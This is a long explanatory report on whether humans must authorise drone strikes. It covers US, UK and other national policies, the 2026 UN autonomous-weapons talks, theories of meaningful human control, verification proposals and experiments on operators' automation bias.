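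The order also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance. A framework issued with the Biden memorandum had barred using AI to remove the human from the loop in presidential decisions about nuclear weapons. Congress had included a similar principle in its defence act for fiscal year 2025, and a presidential memorandum cannot repeal an act of Congress.

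Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former marine, objected to the speed of the rewrite. In a 12 June letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or local civilians. He argued that a host country might then restrict American bases or flights, which would give an enemy a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon.

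One of his six questions was how the Pentagon was balancing quick adoption against the risk of manipulation intended to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. He also asked whether allies received briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory. He wanted replies by 26 June, but told NOTUS later that month that he had not heard back.

Gallego's letter is one of the clearest official attempts to connect outside interference with the rules on autonomous weapons, but it is not an example of a state returning to human authorisation after a hijacking. He described manipulation as a future risk and asked mainly about testing, safeguards and planning. He mentioned the danger of reducing people's ability to exercise judgement, but did not propose that a person approve every strike.

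Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 update, was less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that the existing version was meant to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have good reason to avoid drones that might attack their own troops, but that incentive is weaker when the likely victims are civilians far from any American unit.

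The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published its analysis. The September deadline has since passed with no known public release, so there is no basis for saying what changed. The Pentagon may have a new version that it has not published. The 2023 directive was cleared for public release, but the Pentagon can restrict a later version, and it did not publish its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026.

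According to the NDTV report, that doctrine has a new chapter on future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of war and enemy advances may require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter does not authorise a particular weapon, but it suggests that military planners expect to move away from human authorisation.

The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September, to get more drones into service. Officials want the command to start operating by 1 October 2027 and plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The mission statement in the memo covers building large numbers of affordable drones and adapting them quickly, but not who authorises a strike.

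### What Congress has required

Directive 3000.09 is an order from the Pentagon to its own staff. It is not a statute, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. American law has so far mostly required the Pentagon to report what it does, as the Congressional Research Service sets out:

- Since the defence act for fiscal year 2024, the defence secretary has had to tell the congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.

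- The act for 2025 requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

- The act for 2026 requires notice to Congress of any waiver under the directive.

The law on waivers makes it harder to skip the senior review secretly, but it does not require Congress to approve a waiver. The law could still matter, because the Pentagon has revealed little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Congressional committees may learn about a new directive or a waiver long before the public does.

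In June 2026 the Senate was preparing a stronger measure in its next defence bill. It would ban the use of AI to plan military attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and require reports on incidents involving autonomous weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat who wrote some of the provisions, argued that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". The measure had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

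The Senate's wording would give the directive's main phrase the force of law, making it harder for a future defence secretary to drop. But it would also keep the directive's ambiguity, because the bill did not specify what human judgement involves. The commander who sent a drone over an airfield for thirty minutes to select its own targets could argue that she had complied.

### Britain's existing policy is already flexible

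Britain's written policy was already less strict than the 2026 debate about taking humans out of the loop suggests.

The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. Under the second option, a drone could choose its own targets in an area a commander had approved in advance. As in the United States, the amount of human involvement depends on the situation.

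Britain has also said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. That promise is difficult to test because the government has avoided a working definition. In 2017 its military doctrine described such a system as one that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which would exclude almost every existing drone. A House of Lords committee recommended adopting a practical definition in *Proceed with Caution* (2023), but the government declined.

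Officials who want more freedom may therefore be able to get it without replacing the 2022 policy, by interpreting "context-appropriate" more loosely for a drone that must work through jamming. A public decision to drop the human choice of targets would still matter, because commanders and manufacturers would learn from it that the government accepts weapons it has so far been reluctant to use.

### Rules in Ukraine, Israel, Russia and China

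**Ukraine** has no known general rule requiring human authorisation to fire. The two Ukrainian interceptors described earlier do similar work, but only one has a human in the loop, so inferring a national rule from a single drone is risky.

**Israel** has not published a directive comparable to the American one. In April 2024 the Israel Defence Forces told the *Guardian* that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to check that targets comply with international law and the army's own restrictions. Together with the approval by authorised officers described earlier, this amounts to a claim that humans authorise strikes. But the detailed orders are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they cover every drone or what counts as an independent examination. Israel also developed the Harpy, which selects enemy radars without approval for each attack.

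**Russia**'s defence ministry approved a concept for AI weapons in 2022. In UN papers, Russia has argued that states can keep control by limiting a weapon's targets, operating time and area, or by keeping the ability to intervene, and that each state should choose its own methods. None of these methods requires a person to approve each strike, and no known binding public Russian rule does either.

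**China** has called for weapons to remain under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. But the weapons it has described to the UN as unacceptable are only those that are lethal, operate without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and change their own behaviour by learning. A drone that selects its own targets but can be switched off would not fit that description. China has not published the rules that its own drone units follow.

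In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This understanding between the United States and China does not cover drone strikes with conventional weapons.

### Rules in France, Germany, India and South Korea

**France** distinguishes fully autonomous lethal weapons from lethal weapons with some autonomous functions. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, promised in 2019 that France would not let a fully autonomous machine make life-and-death decisions. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones, under conditions that include human command and control.

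France defines "fully autonomous" narrowly, as a weapon that can change its own operating rules and act outside the limits its commanders have set. A drone that selects a tank within those limits might therefore count as partly autonomous in France and autonomous in the United States. The French promise rules out weapons beyond commanders' control, but it does not clearly require human authorisation for each strike.

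**Germany's** 2021 coalition agreement used similar language, rejecting lethal autonomous weapons that are completely outside human control. The agreement was a political promise, and the government that made it collapsed in 2024. When parliament's budget committee agreed in 2022 to arm Germany's Heron TP drones, the government's position was that people would decide when to fire. German law also requires parliament to approve armed missions abroad, but not individual strikes.

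The European Union's AI Act does not fill this gap for either country, because it does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes.

**India**'s new security tests cover equipment but not the decision to fire. Its armed forces also received a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in October 2024. The framework's five main principles are reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy, none of which requires a human to authorise an attack.

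**South Korea** is not known to have a public law that requires human authorisation for each drone strike. Its broad AI law, which took effect in January 2026, exempts AI used only for national defence. The Super aEgis II turret has a manual firing command, but the company's engineer said it was added because customers requested it, so it is not evidence of a national rule.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Britain, Ukraine, Russia, China, France, Germany and South Korea have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and India have not, although American policy requires legal reviews anyway. A review can lead a state to reject an unpredictable drone or limit where it may fly, but Article 36 does not require a person to approve each attack.

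### The rules compared

The entries describe public rules and official statements. Secret orders may be stricter or looser.

| State | Who must authorise a strike | Main exceptions or gaps | Binding in law? | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No general requirement for each target. Commanders and operators exercise "appropriate" judgement | Senior officials can approve autonomous weapons, some defensive ones need no senior review, and waivers are possible | The directive binds the Pentagon internally. Statutes require reports and notices | Little change in 2023. The 2026 order and doctrine point towards more autonomy, but no new directive is public |
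| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate" human involvement, not always for each target | A person may only set the weapon's limits | No, it is policy | Officials considered loosening it in 2026 |
| Ukraine | Depends on the weapon | Octopus needs no approval for each interception | No known general rule | More autonomous weapons in use, but no known change in a written rule |
| Israel | Authorised officers, according to the army | The orders are secret, and the Harpy selects radars by itself | Military orders, not a known statute | No confirmed public change |
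| Russia | No known requirement for each target | Limits on time, area and targets can count as control | No known rule | No confirmed public change |
| China | "Human control", without a public rule for each target | Its description of unacceptable weapons is very narrow | No known rule | No confirmed public change |
| France | Human command, not clearly for each target | Weapons with partial autonomy are acceptable | No, it is policy | No confirmed change since 2021 |
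| Germany | People decide when armed Heron TP drones fire, by government commitment | The broader promise covers only weapons completely outside human control | Parliament approves missions, not strikes | No confirmed public change |
| India | No public requirement | New drone tests concern equipment | No known rule on authorisation | Tighter on parts and software, no known change on authorisation |
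| South Korea | No public requirement | The AI law exempts national defence | No known rule on authorisation | No confirmed public change |

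## What is meaningful human control, and why have states not agreed on it?

Meaningful human control is the standard that people must have enough information, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. In September 2026, states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed that complying with the law of war requires human control and judgement. They did not agree that a person must authorise each strike, and in November they left open whether any new rules would be binding.

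The phrase "meaningful human control" has spread partly because it is vague. Campaigners can use it to demand that a person authorise every shot, while an army lawyer can apply it to an autonomous drone if the commander understood what the drone would do.

### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty clause on weapons reviews, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013. The British government had promised that people would always control its weapons, and the group complained that nobody had explained what this control involved. It asked for a rule requiring meaningful human control over every individual attack.

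The group developed the idea in a briefing paper for a UN expert meeting in 2014. The paper started from two cases that the group expected almost everyone to reject. In one, a weapon applies force without any human control. In the other, a person presses the fire button whenever a computer prompts him to, without knowing what he is firing at.

There is a lot of room for disagreement between those two cases. *The End of the Loop*, a law journal article (DiNapoli, 2026), compares four later definitions.

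| Organisation | What people need to know | Must they be able to stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control, 2014 | The full situation around the target, with time to think about it | Yes, rapidly |
| Center for a New American Security, 2015 | Enough about the target, weapon and context to make sure the attack is lawful | No |
| Article 36, 2016 | Accurate information about the aim, the technology and the context | Yes |
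| International Committee of the Red Cross, 2017 | Enough about the weapon, its surroundings and how the two interact | Yes |

Suppose an operator chooses a howitzer as the target, authorises the attack and hands over to last-mile autonomy, and then jamming cuts the link. A human authorised the strike, but nobody can stop it any more, so it may lack meaningful human control under three of these definitions. By contrast, the Center for a New American Security's definition could cover a drone that selects its own targets, as long as the people who launched it knew enough. Meaningful human control can therefore be stricter or looser than human authorisation, depending on which definition a state adopts.

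### Two conditions for control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to work out what control consists of. They began with a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people control their actions when those actions come from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. A driver who would brake for a child controls the car in this sense, even if no child appears.

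Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea to people and machines working together, and proposed two conditions:

1. Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts changed, its behaviour would change to match.

2. Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

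A captain who wants to silence a howitzer that is shelling a village might send a drone to search a patch of ground for twenty minutes and attack any howitzer it finds. While the drone is in the air, an ambulance might pull up beside the gun to collect wounded men. The captain would not want to attack then, and the law protects both the ambulance and the wounded.

Tracking depends on whether the drone would hold fire because of the ambulance. If its software only matches the outline of a gun, it would fire anyway and fail the condition. A pilot watching the video could satisfy the condition, and perhaps software that recognises ambulances and waits could too. The captain could also pick an area that no ambulance is likely to enter, but the gun's crew might still surrender there, and the drone wouldn't detect it.

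Tracing depends on what the captain knows. She needs a fair idea of what the software confuses with a howitzer, which might include a lorry carrying long pipes. She doesn't have it if the drones arrived that morning with only a leaflet promising 95 percent accuracy. The engineer who wrote the software may understand its mistakes very well, but he knows nothing about this village, so the strike can't be traced to anyone who understands both.

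| Version of the strike | Human authorisation | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained pilot watches clear video until impact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A soldier approves a blurred picture in two seconds | Yes | Barely | Doubtful |
| Software selects the gun in an evacuated area, and the captain knows its limits | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Software selects the gun near houses, and nobody knows how often it errs | No | No | No |
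| A hijacker takes over the piloted drone and fires | From the wrong person | No, the drone responds to the hijacker's reasons | Only to the hijacker |

On this account, human authorisation is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for meaningful human control. The account also explains what goes wrong in a hijacking better than the loop terms do. The drone no longer responds to the people whose reasons ought to count.

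Neither condition specifies how fully it must be met, although no drone responds to every reason its commander has and no commander understands all of the software. A government lawyer could also describe the captain's reason very broadly, as "destroy howitzers in this area", and then almost any working drone would satisfy tracking. The two conditions are useful for finding what is missing from a particular strike, but a treaty would need something more specific.

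### An army lawyer's case for human control

DiNapoli, a major in the US Army's legal corps, thinks the Pentagon should adopt meaningful human control for all its use of AI in targeting and stop describing people as "in" or "on" the loop. His main complaint is that the right term depends on how one defines the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that would fly with its fighters and carry out a pilot's instructions, and experts already disagree about which term would describe that pilot.

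He also objects that "in the loop" sets no minimum quality for the person's involvement, and that it distracts from earlier human decisions about design and testing. Officials have used the phrase to promise different things. In 2021 a colonel responsible for defences against small drones said the Pentagon had no authority to take the human out of the loop. Three years later Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

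DiNapoli considers control generally meaningful if "a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". He does not require the ability to stop an attack, because he considers that requirement too narrow and inconsistent with what states do. His evidence for this is a little weak. He cites an estimate that at least 30 countries use autonomous or semi-autonomous defensive systems, but their crews can usually stop them. Artillery would have been a better example, because nobody can recall a shell after firing it.

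Unlike the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, his proposal usefully covers software that suggests targets, such as Israel's Gospel program, which recommends them to human analysts. In 2020 the US Army tested three programs that together gathered intelligence, turned it into coordinates and matched the coordinates with weapons. The directive does not apply to any of the three because none is itself a weapon.

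DiNapoli believes that the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control in practice, "albeit in a disjointed form". The US government has nevertheless rejected the phrase repeatedly, and he suspects that it sometimes reads "control" as meaning hands on the controls. A US working paper from August 2018 gave a better reason for preferring "judgment": an operator might control every function of a weapon and still approve its suggestions by reflex. (Whether operators do this is a question for experiments.)

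If DiNapoli is right, the United States could accept the phrase without changing any of its weapons. Its acceptance would then be of little use to anyone who wants human authorisation to fire, because the commander whose drone selects its own targets over an airfield could pass DiNapoli's test.

### Accountability, law and dignity

The best-known argument about accountability comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, nobody can fairly be blamed, because the programmer didn't choose the target, the commander couldn't foresee the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

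Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, applies this to jammed drones. International criminal law generally requires intent, so a commander is unlikely to face prosecution for launching a drone that later, out of contact and unobserved, kills someone in a way the commander could not have foreseen. He gives the example of the Zaporizhzhia petrol station strike, in which he believes the operators selected a category of target but not a particular victim.

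The usual reply, which the legal scholar Michael Schmitt made in 2013, is that the commander is responsible for the decision to launch. A commander who sends a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians into a crowded town has already committed a crime, whatever it hits. This covers obvious recklessness, but not the commander who took reasonable care and whose software failed anyway.

But people also escape punishment for strikes they authorised themselves. In August 2021 an American drone crew killed ten civilians in Kabul after mistaking an aid worker's car for a bomber's. People had watched the car for hours and approved the strike, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Knowing who decided doesn't make that person guilty, and a state can owe compensation whether or not any individual meant harm. The accountability gap is therefore real but narrower than campaigners tend to suggest.

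The argument from the law of war concerns judgement. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) sets out, the parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Software may recognise a tank with twelve people standing next to it, but whether an attack would be proportionate depends on what the tank is about to do. Destroying a wreck has much less military value than destroying a tank that is preparing to fire on a hospital.

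Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that the commander can make that assessment before launch, by choosing an area where civilians are very unlikely to be. This works well at sea and fairly well on a stretch of front that civilians have left. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described one such use: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". That may be lawful if the area holds only enemy soldiers who are still fighting, but nobody is there to notice if this is untrue or becomes untrue after launch.

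Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, presented the argument from dignity to the Human Rights Council in 2013. It holds that a machine cannot grasp what it means to kill a person, and that people should not die by a process in which nobody considered their lives. Critics reply that a mine or a shell doesn't consider anyone's life either, and that the victim dies in each case. The strength of this reply depends largely on whether the gunner who fired the shell made a decision about people in a way that the drone's commander did not.

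The argument from dignity applies only to weapons that attack people, so it gives no grounds for objecting to a drone that hunts for unattended radars. This is one reason the Red Cross and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots want to ban autonomous weapons that target people but only restrict some others.

### Speed, accuracy, jamming and rivals

The need for speed is the easiest military argument to accept, at least for defence against a mass drone attack. But it only justifies fast defensive weapons aimed at objects. A drone that spends half an hour searching for trucks has time to exchange a short message with a human operator, if the message can get through.

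Accuracy is more contested. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine has no fear and no need to defend itself, so it could wait where a frightened soldier would shoot. Russia's delegate made a similar claim at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, speaking of big advantages in reducing harm, according to an unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Whether the claim is true could depend on the situation. Software may be better than an exhausted soldier at telling a tank from a tractor, but much worse at recognising that the men round the tank are trying to surrender.

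For drones in particular, the most important argument concerns jamming, and both sides use it. Militaries point out that a drone that must wait for approval is useless once its link is lost. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that losing the link also removes any way of checking what the drone selected, even after the strike. Limits on area and time help with the first problem, but they don't make it possible to check what the drone selected.

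Another obstacle to agreement is that rivals might ignore the rules. Singapore's delegate told the same meeting that a binding treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with the most capable weapons stayed outside it. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a worrying precedent. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave because of the threat from Russia.

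A state must obey the law of war even when its enemy breaks it, so the argument that rivals will have these weapons is legally weaker than it seems. But it is politically very strong, because a government that expects its neighbour to field autonomous drones will want the option for itself.

### Hijacking in the UN talks

Hijacking appears only briefly in the UN record, as a security problem. Under the 11 guiding principles that states adopted in 2019, anyone developing these weapons should consider safeguards such as "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", along with physical security and the danger that terrorists might acquire the weapons. India's delegate said in September that the newest UN text builds on these principles.

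The principles do not present human authorisation as a defence against hijackers. Russia, the United States, China, Britain, India, France and Germany also did not mention hijacking when they gave their positions in September. They discussed the law of war, definitions, the form of a future agreement and who should take part in the negotiations.

### The September text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), the parties decided in November 2023 that their expert group should continue its work. The group was to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so states could discuss rules without first deciding whether the rules would be binding.

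The group met for 30 days over three years under Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador. His draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026. Human Rights Watch (2025) saw this as related to the meaningful human control it wanted. "Context appropriate" leaves each state about as much freedom as "appropriate" does in the American directive.

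States disagreed for years even about what to call the weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among those who insisted on keeping the word "lethal". The wording affects which weapons a future agreement would cover.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes what an autonomous weapon is, covers risk reduction and accountability, and affirms that states need human control and judgement to comply with international law in armed conflict. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise this judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Indirect control could mean setting limits before launch, so the report does not require human authorisation to fire.

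It was also weaker than the drafts before it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for these changes:

- The text no longer refers to the design and development of the weapons.

- It is limited to the law of war, where earlier drafts covered all international law.

- It drops ethical considerations.

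- It drops the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

In the change most relevant to drone strikes, the American and Russian delegations also removed a provision for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. They spent nearly 15 hours on the text that day, with the UN's cameras off and observers out of the room. The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the session, and neither government answered its questions. Human Rights Watch's account is otherwise consistent with the report but doesn't list this deletion. Austria's delegate also complained to the September meeting that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

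The American delegate instead called the result tremendous progress on "the human element". The delegate could fairly say that every state had accepted the need for human control and judgement. They could all accept it because the text let each state keep its own idea of what control means. Russia repeated at the same meeting that each state should choose its own methods.

### What the review conference decided

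By early September, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate, up from 42 a year before. In October, the Red Cross counted 163 states supporting a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument. An instrument can be a political declaration as well as a binding treaty, so the 163 states did not necessarily all want a treaty.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons before the review conference in Geneva. They aimed to finish within a year, according to a Guardian report summarised by RBC-Ukraine. Around 100 countries supported binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.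 The convention works by consensus, so one objection was enough to block the proposal.

Russia's stated objection was that existing law already covers these weapons. The Insider, again citing the Guardian, reports that Russia also delayed the start of the conference by demanding limits on the participation of the European Union and non-governmental organisations. Diplomats accused Russia of stalling in bad faith. They opposed its position, but the delay itself is documented.

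The same diplomats thought the Americans were looking for a compromise, but a slow one, since the United States suggested taking five years. The US delegation said Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons at a summit that month, but it would not accept a binding treaty.

Several American allies were less committed than their public statements implied. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany had still been among the 42 states that called the draft ready for negotiation in 2025, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. A state can support negotiating a text without wanting it to be legally binding.

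The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, got agreement on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) gives the word as "elaborate". The expert group now has two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

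Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome of the Geneva talks a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swiss foreign ministry release that welcomed a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

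Both reactions are reasonable. The new mandate calls for an instrument, whereas the 2023 mandate called only for elements of one. But the states that blocked negotiations in November can also block the instrument in 2028, and they have given no sign that they want to be bound by it. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch noted that treaties can take as little as 15 months. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions were negotiated quickly, but their supporters left the consensus system and negotiated without the major military powers.

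### Two drones that differ only in software

Even if states agreed that a person must authorise each drone strike, an inspector could not tell by looking at a drone whether it complied. Two drones can look identical when only one has a program that waits for an approval message before attacking.

Except in extreme cases, a drone's hardware does not show how much control a human has over its strikes. A drone with no receiver cannot get human approval after launch, so it must either fly to a fixed target or select its own. A drone with no computer that can recognise objects cannot pick out a tank in its camera image. Most drones relevant to this debate fall in between, because last-mile autonomy, in which the drone steers itself to a target a human has chosen, needs much the same camera and chip as full target selection.

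The inspector could compare the digital fingerprint of the drone's software with that of an approved version, but this would show only what was on the drone that day. The owner could load another version after the inspector left, and armies in Ukraine already update their drones constantly. France and the United States both told the September meeting that states had not yet agreed on how to review weapons after modifications.

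States also have a good reason to keep their drones' software secret, because someone who can read the code may find a way to break into a drone or fool it. A government that fears hijacking will not want foreign inspectors to examine its firing software.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way round this in a 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Each weapon system would record every attack, including what the operator saw and the command they gave. The state would keep the record secret but deposit its digital fingerprint with a treaty organisation at the time of the attack. If a strike later looked suspicious, the organisation could ask for the record and check it against the fingerprint to see whether anyone had altered it.

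This method can work even for one-way drones. The drone destroys itself, but the approval comes from a person's device on the ground, where the record can survive. A state that could produce no record of approval for a strike would have to explain why. The method still has large gaps. Investigators would first have to show whose drone it was, and a record of someone pressing a button doesn't prove that they thought about the decision.

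The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has no inspectors to request such records, and states cut traceability, which the records would depend on, from the September text. Some weapons bans, such as the convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, have done well without inspections. But few armies had much use for blinding lasers, whereas a government that secretly removed the approval step from its drones would get weapons that keep working when the enemy jams them.

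## Do operators exercise real judgement under pressure?

Operators can exercise real judgement, but experiments suggest that people often defer to a machine when they cannot check its advice. Most participants in those experiments were students, online volunteers or army cadets. Nobody appears to have published comparable measurements of trained crews approving strikes in a war, and the evidence from Gaza and Iran comes largely from anonymous officials.

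People can trust software too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should raise doubt. For example, an operator might approve a strike on a school because the software labels it a barracks. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, as when an operator overrules software that has correctly identified a hospital.

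### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put people in charge of a simulated armed drone. Each of the 12 rounds had four steps:

1. The participant watched eight aerial photographs of buildings, each for 650 milliseconds. Every photograph carried a symbol that meant either enemies or civilians.

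2. One photograph came back without its symbol. The participant had to remember which symbol it had carried, and rate their confidence.

3. A robot gave its own opinion. It disagreed with the participant in half of the rounds, whatever the right answer was.

4. The participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. The researchers also showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants did not find out during the task whether their answers were right.

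| | Students, in a laboratory | US adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed it when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

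After the robot disagreed with them, people in the online group were right less than half the time. This can happen because if people are right 65 percent of the time, a robot that contradicts them is wrong 65 percent of the time, and someone who always deferred to it would score only 35 percent.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their identification in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid, and in 65.1 percent when a plain machine showed its answer in a text box, which looks more like military software. Confidence mattered more. Students who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, against 49 for those who changed it. Participants also switched more readily from "enemy" to "civilian" than the other way round, so they seem to have been somewhat reluctant to kill.

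These results are relevant to tampering as well as honest mistakes. If an intruder inserts a false target, the operator can prevent the strike only by doubting what the software shows, and most of these participants deferred to advice that was no better than chance.

But the experiment is weak evidence of how often a trained crew would give way. The participants had no military training and could not zoom in, wait or ask for another picture. Holbrook and colleagues write that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. A crew that had seen its software fail would probably trust it less. The study shows how people behave when they are unsure and have no other information, and a crew with a blurred picture and a few seconds to decide may be in a similar position.

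### Cadets who could check the picture

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Automation bias varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

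In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. Those percentages appear to be out of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. The study's estimates for only the rounds where the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups, were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

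Cadets also paid attention to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when told that it was still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

This is the best evidence so far that future officers can resist bad advice, but it does not show that their training is the reason. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They were also better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 percent right in practice rounds while the public got 52 percent, which is barely above guessing, though the adjusted estimates take practice scores into account. The test also does not show how cadets would perform when tired or frightened, because they took it as a survey for a little course credit.

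The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure is hard to interpret as evidence of strong algorithm aversion. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, and the count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

The cadets could compare the tail in the picture with the tail in the guide, while Holbrook's drone volunteers had only their memory of a symbol that had vanished. The percentages are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that people are better at resisting a machine's advice when they can check it.

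In the 2000s Mary Cummings, then at MIT, tested a simple decision aid for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. The tests revealed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not always improve performance. In another of her experiments, people supervising several simulated drones showed signs of the same bias when the software went ahead unless they objected, an arrangement much like having a human on the loop. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warned that decision aids are particularly vulnerable to problems of automation and accountability. The prototypes are about twenty years old, so the results are better evidence that the problem is persistent than of how today's crews behave.

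Not every study finds such deference. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, found that no participant with a robot adviser reported following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But people cannot always tell what influenced them. Someone who distrusts a computer's morals may also still trust it to recognise a tank.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

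In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published *Lavender*, Abraham's account of a program of that name that the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. The account relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officials. According to passages quoted by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army let officers adopt the program's lists without checking why it had marked someone or looking at the raw intelligence.

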